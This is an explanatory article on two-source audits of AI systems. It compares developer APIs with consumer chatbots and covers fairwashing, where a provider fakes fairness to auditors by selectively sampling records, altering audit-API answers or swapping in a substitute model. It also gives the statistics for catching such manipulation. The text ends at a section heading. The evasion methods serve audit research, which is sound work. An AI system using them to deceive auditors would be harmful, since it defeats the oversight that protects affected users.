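# Two-source audits of deployed AI systems: comparing what an API returns with what users see

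## What is a two-source audit, and why might an API and a product behave differently?

A two-source audit tests a deployed AI system by checking one source of evidence about it against another. Usually one source is an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the system and receive its answers. The other is the user interface, the website or app through which ordinary people use the system. The auditor sends the same question through both, or collects the same records from both, and looks for differences. Much outside testing of AI uses only an API, because software can send thousands of requests that a person would otherwise have to type, but most people use only the product.

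Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* describes an early case of an API and a product giving different answers. In April 2024 Aaron Gordon, a reporter at the nonprofit news outlet, was testing how AI models handled common myths about climate change, using a tool that sent each question to several companies' APIs at once. Asked whether climate change is a hoax, Anthropic's model Claude replied through its API that it had no definitive view and that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". The models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, also queried through APIs, all firmly rejected the idea, as did Claude when Gordon typed the same question into claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two simpler questions, one about cold weather and one about electric cars, produced a similar split.

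The case is weak evidence because Gordon reported no repeated runs and said only that the difference "appears to be due to" the route. Anthropic also updated the API while Gordon was still writing, and one answer changed. The older version had declined to say whether a journalist should take a bribe, while the newer one advised against it.

*Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* (Burke, 2024) reported on an earlier test that used the same tool to put election questions to five companies' models. A Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they did not mirror what a person would experience with a chatbot. Gordon answered objections of this kind by saying that developer tools are the only way to test at scale and are also what the companies sell. An API test is good evidence about what outside programmers receive and may pass on to their own customers, but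 it is weak evidence about the company's chatbot until somebody checks the chatbot too.

### What auditors audit, and three kinds of API

*Auditing large language models* (2023) notes that "audit" means different things in different fields. It distinguishes governance audits of the company, model audits of the underlying model, and application audits of products built on that model. A two-source audit of a chatbot combines elements of the last two, since the API brings the auditor fairly close to the model and the user interface shows the application.

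What a comparison can establish depends on the kind of API. A developer API is the commercial API on which outside programmers build their own products, and Gordon's tool used several of them. Comparing one with the company's chatbot can check whether results from the API hold for people who use the chatbot. A research API gives approved researchers data about a platform's public content, such as posts or videos, and a comparison can check whether those records are complete and accurate. A company opens an audit API so that a regulator or auditor can test its system, and a comparison can check whether the company gives the auditor the same decisions that it gives its users.

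How closely an API should match the product depends on the kind of API. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) treats an API for social media data as redundant with the platform's website. The API only saves researchers from having to scrape the site, or copy its pages with software, so the two should match exactly. There is no reason to expect an exact match from a developer API, which a company sells as a component for others to build around, so a gap between ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer API is not evidence that the company is cheating its regulators. An audit API should match the live system, but evidence about real ones is harder to get. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had no regulator's access and simulated their audit API.

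### One message through a chatbot

The easiest way to see why an API and a product might behave differently is to follow a single message. In *Caught in the Cascade*, Neumann and Singh imagine a user of a mental health chatbot who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The deployment layers, meaning everything a product adds around a model, sit between that user and the model. Companies do not publish the full sequence, so the order below is simplified, and real systems may loop back through some of the steps.

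The message arrives attached to an account. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the account's subscription tier, experimental test groups and optional features among the things that can affect the answer. Software called a router may then choose which model replies. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* described a router that picks between quick chat models and slower reasoning models according to the conversation, and announced that some conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, added in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message and is temporary. A distressed user could therefore get consecutive replies from different models. Employers can also influence the choice, because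 OpenAI lets workspace administrators redirect automatic reasoning requests to a model called Thinking mini.

Another possible cause is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's message and usually does not show the user. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's website and apps begin every conversation with one, which supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic revises these prompts periodically, but the revisions do not apply to its API. It publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions it uses in other chats.

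Memory gives the model material about the user from earlier turns of the conversation, saved facts and custom instructions. In Neumann and Singh's example, the chatbot supplements the user's three-word message with their recent messages about project deadlines and late nights at work. That pattern triggers counselling guidelines that add advice about the workplace.

The model generates its answer one fragment of text at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Several settings can change the result, including temperature, which controls how often less likely fragments come up, and the amount of reasoning before the answer. In a chatbot, the provider generally chooses these settings. It also chooses the model snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model. Wang and colleagues note that commercial providers do not generally reveal which snapshot produced a given reply.

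If the product offers web search or other tools, the model may use them, and their results become further input. Filters can then block or alter the answer, and they may also act on the incoming message. In the mental health example, a safety filter combines everything gathered so far and escalates the case as possible burnout. Finally, the interface displays the output to the user with headings, links and citations.

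Different parties control different parts of this path. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes two overlapping cascades. In one, behaviour compounds through connected components, and in the other, different actors each influence part of the system. The final reply may reflect choices made by a model developer, a firm that built an application and a user who changed a setting months ago.

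### The same message through a developer API

Suppose a researcher sends "I'm feeling overwhelmed" through a developer API with no system prompt, history or tools. Those three words are the researcher's entire input to the model, and adding anything else is up to the caller. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) had to make each of these choices in *Challenges of Auditing*, when they put patients' health questions to OpenAI's models. They left the system prompt empty throughout, gave GPT-5.3 no tools, and turned on web search and selected high reasoning effort for GPT-5.4, to mirror what they had observed in ChatGPT.

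The following table sets the two paths side by side. It draws on the longer, nine-layer comparison by Wang and colleagues.

| Step | Chatbot product | Developer API |
|---|---|---|
| Account and routing | Account, plan and conversation can affect which model answers | Caller names a model; some hidden routing may remain |
| System prompt | Provider supplies it | Normally absent unless the caller writes one |
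| Memory | Product can add history, saved facts and preferences | Absent unless the caller supplies context |
| Model and settings | Provider sets most of them; user may pick from a menu | Caller picks a model and any settings the provider exposes |
| Search and other tools | May start automatically | Off unless the caller turns them on |
| Output filter | Provider may block or change answers | Some provider checks may remain; caller can add others |
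| Display | Formatted page with links and citations | Raw text or data; caller designs the display |

The right-hand column does not describe the bare model, because a provider can also add controls and software to its API. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, monitoring of some API requests can stop a conversation for review. The model also does not accept a custom temperature, so OpenAI now controls a setting that callers once chose. In November OpenAI offered healthcare configurations through the API, which pair a model with ready-made software for clinical questions and, when the model searches the web, a dedicated index of medical sources. A statement that a model was "tested through the API" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the configuration.

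Pu and colleagues observe that researchers can configure an API with settings similar to the consumer chatbot's, but cannot fully replicate the product because not all of its configuration is public.

### Where a second source comes from

Auditors have practical reasons to want evidence from outside the company's own API. Practitioners who took part in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a study of audit tools, said corporate control over APIs had made investigators distrustful. They also said companies often omitted or only partly disclosed details such as how they had sampled the data and which model version was running.

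A second source can fill that gap if the auditor has reason to trust it. In the theory of two-source audits, this is called a "trusted source", one the auditor assumes shows the system's real behaviour. How far the auditor can rely on that assumption varies with the source.

The public user interface is the most direct candidate for a trusted source because it is what people use. But it can be trusted only if the company does not recognise the auditor and prepare special answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing network addresses and imitating the habits of normal users, which makes recognition harder but not impossible.

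Many products adapt to each user, so researchers also create and run sock-puppet accounts to record what a platform shows. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* mentions Selenium, an open-source tool for automating web browsers, as a popular way to simulate user profiles while collecting pages. Researchers can give two accounts histories that differ in only one trait and compare what each account is shown. These accounts are less realistic than those of real users because their activity is scripted and doesn't come from a person's daily life.

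Users can donate records of what a system actually showed them, which reflect the history and personal settings that a sock puppet lacks. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of earlier algorithm audits, counted 16 that had gathered data from crowds of users. It urged auditors to gather more, because such data come from the real world and can support some causal conclusions. But volunteers choose to take part, so they may differ from other users in ways the auditor cannot see.

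An auditor can also hold a private reference dataset of cases with known outcomes and check an audit API's answers against it. A well-matched dataset gives a very clean baseline, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say it is costly to acquire and consider a perfect match a strong assumption.

### Harmless differences and deception

An auditor who finds a difference between the two sources does not yet know what caused it or whether anyone meant to mislead. Most of the known causes are mundane.

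Product design is the most obvious reason an API and a product might behave differently. A company may put safeguards into its own chatbot and let developers who buy API access choose their own. In Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Anthropic's head of trust and safety said the company's election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve controls in the API later. The company stated this policy openly, though it could be criticized because API answers reach the public through other firms' products.

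An API and a product may also run different model versions. OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes that it had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and was making no API changes at that time. Anyone who tested GPT-4o through the API the next day would have been testing a model that ChatGPT no longer offered. OpenAI's API also has a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whichever model is newest in ChatGPT for paying users. The company moved it to new snapshots on 7 October and 24 November 2026, and on both dates recommended other models for developers' finished products. Two researchers who run the same code with that name a few weeks apart may therefore be testing different models. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* argues that published safety evaluations have a similar problem because they usually describe a particular model, while people use a system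 whose prompts, moderation and routing can change after the evaluation.

The two routes can also give different answers by chance. A model draws its words from a probability distribution, so the same request can get different answers even through the same route. Auditors call this within-source variation. Suppose a model hedges on the climate question in three runs out of ten through either route. An auditor who tries each route once has a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) of getting one hedged answer and one firm answer, even though the routes behave identically. Gordon's single comparison cannot rule out chance. Larger studies, including Wang and colleagues', repeat every question for this reason.

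Deception is one possible reason for a difference between the API and the product. Fairwashing means making a system look fair to an auditor while users get an unfair one. A company could do this by serving a fair substitute model through its audit API while keeping a discriminatory one in the live product. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only the audit API may be unable to tell.

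The charge holds only if the company pretended that the two systems were the same, and Anthropic did not. It sold API access as a separate product, under terms that made developers responsible for evaluating whether the outputs were appropriate. It had also told Proof News that its chatbot's election safeguards did not extend to the API. Gordon complained about poor disclosure, saying that users and paying developers had no reliable way to learn which safeguards applied to the version they were using.

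## Can an auditor with only one source tell that it is being deceived?

An auditor with only one source usually cannot tell that it is being deceived if the company knows what it is measuring. The auditor may notice a careless deception, but a careful company can give it exactly the data that an honest company would have supplied. How the company does this depends on whether the auditor collects records of the system's past decisions or sends new queries to the system.

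### Records of past decisions

Published datasets, scraped pages and files donated by users show what a system did for real people. They do not show what it would have done if those people had asked for something else. Consider an imaginary lender with two loan products. It approves 80% of applicants for the first and 20% for the second, regardless of sex. Three-quarters of men choose the first product, but only a quarter of women do. The overall approval rates are then:

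Men: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

Women: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

Auditors often summarise such a gap as disparate impact, the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. Here it is 35/65, or 0.54, so this lender would fail the common threshold of 0.8, which comes from US guidelines on employment discrimination.

An auditor with records of only sex and outcome might conclude that the lender turns down women it would have approved if they were men. Adding the choice of product would correct that mistake, since men and women have the same approval rate within each product. But the auditor still could not tell from the records whether women chose the second product because they preferred it or because the lender's website steered them towards it. To find out, the auditor would need to see what the website offers a man and a woman who are otherwise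 identical.

Some people and content are also missing from the records. Applicants who gave up halfway through the form never received a decision, and users who left a service in anger are unlikely to donate their files to a study of it. A scraper misses pages behind a login and posts deleted before it ran. These gaps can change the result. Suppose the lender's customers donate their decisions to an auditor, but refused women are half as likely to do so as everyone else. For every 35 approved women who donate, only about 33 refused women do, instead of 65, so women's approval rate appears to be 52% instead of 35%. The ratio rises from 0.54 to 0.80, and the lender seems to pass. Although nobody has lied, the auditor cannot correct the figure without knowing how many refused women didn't donate.

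A company that selects the records itself can produce the same distortion on purpose. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) studies a company that publishes a sample of its real decisions as evidence of fairness. A crude way to cheat would be to sort the decisions by sex and outcome, then publish however many from each category make the approval rates equal. An auditor might catch this, because the people in the sample would have unusual incomes or ages for their group. The paper's method also equalises the approval rates, but it picks records that keep the sample as close as possible to the full set of applicants.

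In a simulation by Fukuchi and colleagues, a lender whose approval rates differed by 20 percentage points published 200 of its 1,000 decisions. The gap in the published sample fell below 10 points. A detector then compared the incomes in the published sample with those of an independent sample of 200 applicants. At the lender's best setting, the statistical tests raised an alarm about 5% of the time, as often as they would for an honest sample. Because the detector didn't have the lender's decisions on its own 200 applicants, it could check whether the people in the published sample were representative, but not whether the lender had treated similar people differently outside that sample.

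A company can distort what an auditor sees without falsifying any records. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the advertisements on its platforms. Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted what they turned up. Every advertisement the regulators could still find was real, but their searches no longer gave a fair picture of how common scams were.

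### Queries and the company's answers

An auditor who sends queries can run the experiment missing from the records by submitting the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and checking whether the decision changes.

An auditor with only an audit API doesn't know what real users send, so it could miss a disparity even if every answer were honest. If it submitted equal numbers of men and women for each of the imaginary lender's products, it would find a 50% approval rate for both sexes and a ratio of 1.0, while the ratio among actual applicants was 0.54. Both ratios are correct, because the first describes the lender's rule and the second describes what happens to the people who apply.

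The API's answers may not be honest, because the company controls them. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in a paper first released as *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (2023), argue that an auditor with only the audit API cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold.

Suppose an auditor sends a lender 200 applications and the approvals that come back give a ratio of 0.81. A dishonest lender may have altered some of those answers, but a fair and honest lender could have returned the same answers to the same applications. Any test the auditor runs on them, however sophisticated, must therefore give the same result in both cases.

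This makes passing much weaker evidence than failing. A company has little reason to make itself look less fair than it is, so a failed audit probably reflects a real problem (or a bad choice of queries). A pass could come from a fair system or from a manipulated one, and even an honest company cannot prove its honesty through the API.

The argument assumes that the company knows which queries come from the auditor. This is nearly always true for an audit API, since the company built it for audits. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, add that auditors currently have to notify platforms before an audit. They also assume that the company receives every query at once, which they describe as the worst case for the auditor. Sending queries one at a time makes it harder for the company to work out the smallest set of changes, but the company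 can avoid that calculation by running a fair substitute model from the first query.

The company must also know how the auditor will measure fairness. If the auditor kept its measure secret, the company would have to satisfy several at once. Equal approval rates are particularly easy to fake because they depend only on the outcomes. A measure that also depends on whether each decision was correct gives the company less freedom, but the auditor then needs to know the correct decisions.

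The most doubtful assumption is that the auditor has no idea what the individual answers should be. A lender that suddenly approved women with no income and large debts would look suspicious whatever its overall ratio. The 2023 paper cites Fukuchi and colleagues for the claim that a company can keep manipulated answers consistent, but their work concerned records that the company had selected. Selecting records is easier than answering queries that someone else has chosen. An auditor can look for contradictions by repeating a query or sending two nearly identical ones. The substitute model is again the company's best defence, because it applies one rule to every query, so its answers do not contradict each other.

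### How many answers must a company alter?

A company that alters individual answers can raise its ratio simply by telling the auditor that it approved some of the disadvantaged applicants it actually refuses. Let Y be the advantaged group's acceptance rate, μ the true ratio, and γ the manipulation rate, which here is the share of the disadvantaged group's refusals that the company reports as approvals.

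The disadvantaged group's true acceptance rate is μY, so the company really refuses a share 1 − μY of that group. Turning a fraction γ of those refusals into approvals gives a reported acceptance rate of

μY + γ(1 − μY)

Dividing by Y gives the ratio that the auditor calculates:

reported ratio = μ + γ(1/Y − μ) = μ(1 − γ) + γ/Y

Suppose the system accepts 50% of men and 12% of women, so that μ is 0.24 and 1/Y is 2. To report a ratio of 0.80, the company needs 0.24 + 1.76γ = 0.80, so γ is about 0.32. Of every 100 women, the system refuses 88, and the company reports 28 of those as approved. This raises the women's reported rate to 40% and the reported ratio to 40/50. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues obtained matching figures in an experiment on Adult, a widely used set of US census records. The true ratio was 0.24, and the simulated company altered 32% of the eligible answers.

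An auditor may accept a ratio slightly below its threshold. If the threshold is τ and the tolerated shortfall is ε, the company passes when

μ + γ(1/Y − μ) ≥ τ − ε

An acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%, so 1/Y is at least 1, while the true ratio of a company that needs to cheat is below 1. The quantity 1/Y − μ is therefore positive, and dividing by it leaves the direction of the inequality unchanged:

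γ ≥ (τ − ε − μ) / (1/Y − μ)

The 2023 paper prints a different bound, which is wrong. Its derivation uses the threshold τ where it should use the true ratio μ, and the denominator is negative because 1/Y is larger than τ. Even a company that altered nothing could satisfy the printed condition and still fail the audit. The mistake does not affect the formula for the reported ratio or the argument that the manipulation is undetectable.

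The corrected condition also shows that selective systems are easier to fake. In the table below, the true ratio is 0.24, the target is 0.80, and no shortfall is tolerated. Only how many men the system accepts varies.

| Men accepted | Women really accepted | Women reported as accepted | Share of refused women the company must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21.6% | 72% | 64% |
| 50% | 12% | 40% | 32% |
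| 10% | 2.4% | 8% | 6% |

To hide the same ratio between two groups' acceptance rates, a hiring system that accepts one man in ten would need to alter very few answers, while a generous lender would need to alter most of its refusals.

Companies close to the threshold need to change even less. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues measure the difference between two groups' acceptance rates instead of the ratio. If that difference is one percentage point too large and the auditor sends 400 queries, half for each group, the company has to change only two answers, because each change moves one group's rate by half a point. With 40 women and 360 men, changing the answer for one woman would be enough, because it moves the women's rate by 2.5 points. An auditor should therefore avoid querying few people from either group.

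### Explanations can also mislead

An auditor might ask the company to explain its decisions as well as report them, but this may fail. In *Fairwashing*, the paper that brought the term into this literature, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how a company could use a misleading explanation to make an unfair model look fair.

The program LaundryML searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a complicated model but appear fairer than the model. A company could then present one of these lists as an account of how its model works. In a test on the Adult data, the real model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates that differed by 13 percentage points. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of only 5.8 points. A tool that ranks the influence of each factor placed sex second for the real model and last for the rule list.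 On a dataset about reoffending, the best list agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, so the program cannot always find a convincing imitation.

It was easier to mislead people one at a time. For every woman in the test who had received an unfavourable prediction and whose local comparison group showed a clear gap, LaundryML could find a set of rules that gave her the same outcome and showed no unfairness among similar people. In a related result, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that a single explanation cannot prevent a remote service from lying about its reasons, because the service can construct one that leaves out the discriminatory factor. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and gives a false reason. The person turned away cannot check whether the bouncer applied the stated rule to anyone else.

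Explanations at least give an auditor more to test. Aïvodji and colleagues found that their rule lists tended to match the real model slightly less well on people outside the group for whom they had built the explanation. An auditor who collected more decisions might notice the mismatch, but only if those decisions came from the real model.

### Choosing better questions

Another hope was that an auditor could leave a company little room to cheat by choosing its queries well. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), by Yan and Zhang, introduced a standard called manipulation-proofness. It addresses a different deception, in which the company answers truthfully during the audit and changes its model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers to the audited queries, since the auditor could repeat them, but it can behave differently on everything else. An audit is manipulation-proof if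 no such change could alter the fairness measure by more than a small amount.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this standard is very hard to meet when a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. Suppose the auditor has checked 10% of all possible men and 10% of all possible women. The company could then switch to a model that accepts every remaining man and no remaining woman, or the reverse. The difference between men's and women's acceptance rates would vary by 180 percentage points between those two models, out of a possible 200. Answers about the people checked reveal nothing about the rest, so no strategy for choosing queries can beat random sampling, and the auditor can narrow the range only by asking about more people.

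Real models have limited flexibility, so the paper also tested 500 configurations of four common model types on three datasets. The more flexible configurations left more room for manipulation. For most model types, a company could choose the configuration that was hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were two model types on the smallest dataset, which covered 395 students.

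On the two larger datasets, the most accurate configurations were fairly inflexible and left little room for manipulation. A company that wanted the best predictions would therefore tend to choose a model that was easy to audit, but one that wanted to cheat could choose a model that was harder to audit and lose little accuracy. The auditor can use this pattern only if it knows what type of model the company uses, and the theory assumes that the company discloses the type truthfully.

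### What the auditor already knows

The undetectability argument weakens if the auditor has independent knowledge of what the answers should look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* analyzes how much this helps, and first shows that the knowledge must be private. If the company knows which answers the auditor would find believable, it can look for a set of answers to return that is both believable and fair. Comparing the answers with a public dataset therefore doesn't protect the auditor if the company has the same dataset.

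An auditor can check the company's answers against a private dataset of known outcomes, and too many disagreements suggest that the company has altered its answers. But unaltered answers can also be wrong, so the auditor has to allow some disagreement, and a dishonest company can hide its alterations within that allowance.

How well the test works also depends on the composition of the dataset. In the paper's theory, if the known outcomes are already perfectly equal between the two groups, the test never detects a company that makes the smallest changes needed to look fair, because those changes move its answers no further from the auditor's expectations and usually bring them closer. The test works better when the true outcomes are unequal, because artificially equal answers then stand out.

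The experiments used US census data on employment and photographs of celebrities. Simulated companies could typically conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was almost all the unfairness in their models. The auditor then increased its private dataset from 100 cases to 5,000. When the task was to detect whether a celebrity was smiling, the amount a company could hide fell to zero. Honest models make similarly few mistakes on this easy task, so the auditor could set a strict limit on mistakes. In the other three settings, the company could still hide some unfairness from the largest audits.

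These results qualify the 2023 argument without overturning it. The auditor can sometimes detect a manipulation, but only because it has evidence from outside the API. That evidence concerns the correct outcomes, not the decisions of the company's live system. An honest but inaccurate system may refuse a loan that the borrower would have repaid, so a mismatch with the correct outcomes doesn't prove manipulation. Comparing the API's answers with records of the live system's decisions can be a sharper test because it removes that ambiguity.

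### Cryptographic proofs and inside access

An auditor with one source might not need a second if it can force the company to answer truthfully. Cryptography offers some ways to do this. For instance, a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe work that uses such proofs to show that a company trained a decision tree fairly, or to audit a model without seeing its data. A 2025 system issues certificates of fairness for the data a model receives while in use.

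All of these require the company to participate actively, and they may require a lot of computation. A proof that one model is fair also does not show that the decisions users receive are fair if the company runs another model in its product. Certificates based on live data come closest to solving this problem, if the company cannot leave out some of its users.

Secure hardware could instead run the audited model in a protected part of a chip, but the auditor would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the company would have to install its system there. Encrypted inference lets a model process queries that the company cannot read. This would stop the company from altering selected answers, but it would not by itself stop the company from substituting a fair model for the whole audit. Encrypted inference is also slow and often requires changes to the model.

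Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a less demanding method that hides from the company only which answers the auditor reads. The company and auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each one. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of the answers through a cryptographic protocol that keeps the selection secret. Because a dishonest company can't fix only the cases being inspected, it has to make the larger set look fair.

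The auditor still needs to know the true answer in some cases from another source, perhaps by querying the company's public service. In a simulation with a dataset of criminal defendants, the company tried to hide half of the gap between racial groups. With 50 such checks, the chance of catching it rose from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90% with the new method. In a dataset of social media posts where one group was small and the gap was already slight, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8% with the same number of checks. The new method's figures assume a cautious company that alters as many answers as a theorem shows is enough to pass reliably. That number isn't the minimum, so a company willing to risk failure could alter fewer answers and be harder to catch.

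Inside access lets an auditor examine the system directly, including its code, model and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares four types of access and concludes that auditors should at least be able to send queries. It proposes treating an audit as a statistical test of a stated hypothesis, and using that to decide what further access the auditor needs. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that regulators should have more than query access, because their results show how easily a company with a flexible model can evade an audit that relies on query access.

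Inside access could replace a second source only if it covered the whole product that users see, not just the model. The auditor would also need to confirm that the files it inspected were the ones in use, and to know when the company changed them. Working with the company does not guarantee this. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues note that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, which Meta and independent academics ran together.

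An inspector would also need legal authority or the company's consent, staff who could understand the system, and rules to protect users' data and trade secrets. Logs of the live system's decisions might be the most useful thing to obtain. If the inspector could verify that the logs were complete, they would serve as a second source to check against the audit API's answers.

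## How does a second source expose a manipulated one?

A company can change what its audit API returns about a loan applicant, but by then the applicant has usually heard the real decision. An auditor who gets that decision from another source can check the API's answer against it. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, the current version of the paper by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, develops this idea into the Two-Source Audit Model, which compares the audit API's answers with records from a trusted source.

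### Six steps and two verdicts

An audit of this kind can be followed in six steps:

1. The auditor collects records of decisions from the trusted source, such as what a lender told real applicants.
2. The auditor sends a larger set of cases to the audit API. Some of them match the trusted records, and the company doesn't know which.
3. The company answers, honestly or after altering some of the answers.
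4. The auditor calculates a fairness measure, such as disparate impact, from the API's answers.
5. For each case with a trusted record, the auditor predicts what an honest API would have returned and notes whether the API's answer contradicts the prediction.
6. The auditor compares the fairness measure with the legal threshold, and the number of contradictions with the number an honest company would produce.

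The last step produces one verdict on fairness and another on honesty. The auditor needs both because a company can fake a good fairness score. A company that fails on fairness but passes on honesty has a discriminatory system and has not hidden it. If it passes on fairness but fails on honesty, the auditor has grounds to suspect fairwashing and can't rely on the fairness score.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues ask the same two questions in their 2025 paper on auditing with prior knowledge, but use a private dataset of correct outcomes as the second source. They call it "ideal, yet unrealistic" for the auditor to have unaltered answers from the live model. The Two-Source Audit Model needs at least some such answers, perhaps from ordinary accounts or donated records. If the company recognises the auditor's accounts and gives the same false answers through both sources, the auditor will find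 no contradictions. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, the 2023 version of the two-source paper, concedes that the auditor has no chance without the assumption of clean data.

### When the two sources should match exactly

In step 5, the auditor predicts what an honest audit API would return by applying a rule, called a consistency proxy, to a record in the trusted source. Sometimes this rule is trivial, as with a social media API that should return exactly what the website shows.

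With a perfect rule, an honest company never produces an inconsistency, so a single one is enough to show that the API is not reporting what the live system did. The auditor's only problem is finding one. In the earlier example, where the system accepts 50% of men and 12% of women, the company altered about 32% of its refusals of women (γ = 0.32). If the auditor checks n randomly chosen women whom the live system refused, the chance of missing every altered answer is

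(1 − γ)ⁿ

With γ at 0.32, eight checks give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one altered answer.

A company that is barely unfair is harder to catch. In another example from the previous section, a company could pass by changing two answers out of 400. An auditor who checked 127 of the 400 at random would find at least one of the two only 53% of the time.

The rule can also involve arithmetic. The 2023 paper simulated a video platform with 1,000 creators, a third of whom secretly earned $0.10 per view while the rest earned $0.01. The audit API gave each creator's total views and earnings. The website gave the views and pay rate of each video, so a regulator could add up a creator's videos and compare the total with the API. The fairness measure was the chance that the more popular of two creators also earned more. The platform needed a score above 0.8, but its true score was 0.776.

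The simulated platform could pass an audit of its API by understating the earnings of 20% of the favoured creators, but the score calculated from the website stayed at 0.776, which exposed the manipulation. Overstating the earnings of underpaid creators worked less well. It worsened the platform's score at first, because the measure is lowest when half the creators appear to be favoured, and it helped only once the platform had altered many more answers.

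### Why use the API at all?

In the video example, a regulator who can reconstruct every creator's earnings from the website does not need the API. The 2023 paper made this its central result. It called an API "verifiable" if the auditor can check every answer against the second source, and "necessary" if the auditor cannot measure fairness accurately without it. It proved that a verifiable API is not necessary, because the auditor can use the rule that checks the answers to replace them. When an API is necessary, the auditor therefore cannot check every answer and has to take at least some on trust.

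The theorem assumes that the auditor has the time and money to collect everything. Replacing the API on the video platform means collecting every video by every creator in the audit, which may be slow or expensive. So an API that is unnecessary in theory can still be useful, as long as the auditor checks a sample of its responses.

The theorem also concerns a perfect rule. The paper showed that a rule no better than guessing cannot expose any manipulation, but it covered the rules in between, which are probably the most common in practice, in much less detail. It defined an inconsistency as a pair of samples whose probability of occurring together fell below some cut-off, but it did not give the auditor a general way to choose the cut-off or to work out how often the test would detect manipulation. The current version concentrates on these imperfect rules. It measures the rule's accuracy,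 then tests whether there are more inconsistencies than that accuracy can explain.

### When the match is imperfect

When the two sources hold different information, an auditor needs an imperfect rule to compare them. In the 2023 paper's example, based on the Adult census records, a simulated company's audit API received each person's sex, while its public service received only a first name. Adult contains no names, so the researchers assigned each person one at random from the most common names in Pennsylvania in 1990. They then guessed each person's sex from the end of the name and were right 69.1% of the time. A similar rule in the paper's current version is right 94.2% of the time.

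Let p be the probability that the consistency proxy correctly predicts an honest API's answer. An honest company will still produce an inconsistency in a share 1 − p of the checks, because the proxy makes mistakes. With p at 0.942 and 127 checks, the auditor should expect 127 × 0.058, or about 7, inconsistencies from an honest company, so finding one, or even seven, is not evidence of manipulation.

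The auditor has to decide how many are too many. If the checks are independent, the number of inconsistencies from an honest company follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The probability of getting exactly k of them in n checks is

C(n, k) × (1 − p)ᵏ × pⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k checks out of n. The auditor adds up these probabilities to find a number that an honest company would rarely exceed. With 127 checks, an honest company produces 12 or more inconsistencies 6.6% of the time, and 13 or more 3.3% of the time. An auditor who wants to accuse fewer than 5% of honest companies should therefore raise the alarm only above 12.

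For a dishonest company, suppose that every answer is a yes or a no and that the company has altered a share γ of the answers being checked. An altered answer causes an inconsistency when the rule is right, which happens with probability p. When the rule is wrong, its mistake and the company's lie cancel out, and the two sources appear to agree. An unaltered answer causes an inconsistency only when the rule is wrong. The overall rate is therefore

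γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

With γ at 0.32, the probability that a check finds an inconsistency is 0.32 × 0.942 + 0.68 × 0.058, or about 0.34. The auditor should expect about 43 inconsistencies in 127 checks, far above the threshold of 12.

The same formula can be written as (1 − p) + γ(2p − 1), where the first term comes from the rule's mistakes and the second from the company's. The second term shrinks as the rule gets worse and is zero when p is 0.5. An auditor with the 94.2% rule needs about 20 checks to have a 95% chance of catching this company. With the 69.1% rule from 2023, the auditor needs about 170.

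A better rule also helps detect small manipulations, but not very small ones. If the company had altered only two of 400 answers, the alterations would add, on average, about half an inconsistency to the seven the auditor expects anyway, so no sensible threshold could distinguish that company from an honest one.

### Why does the paper report a power of only 70%?

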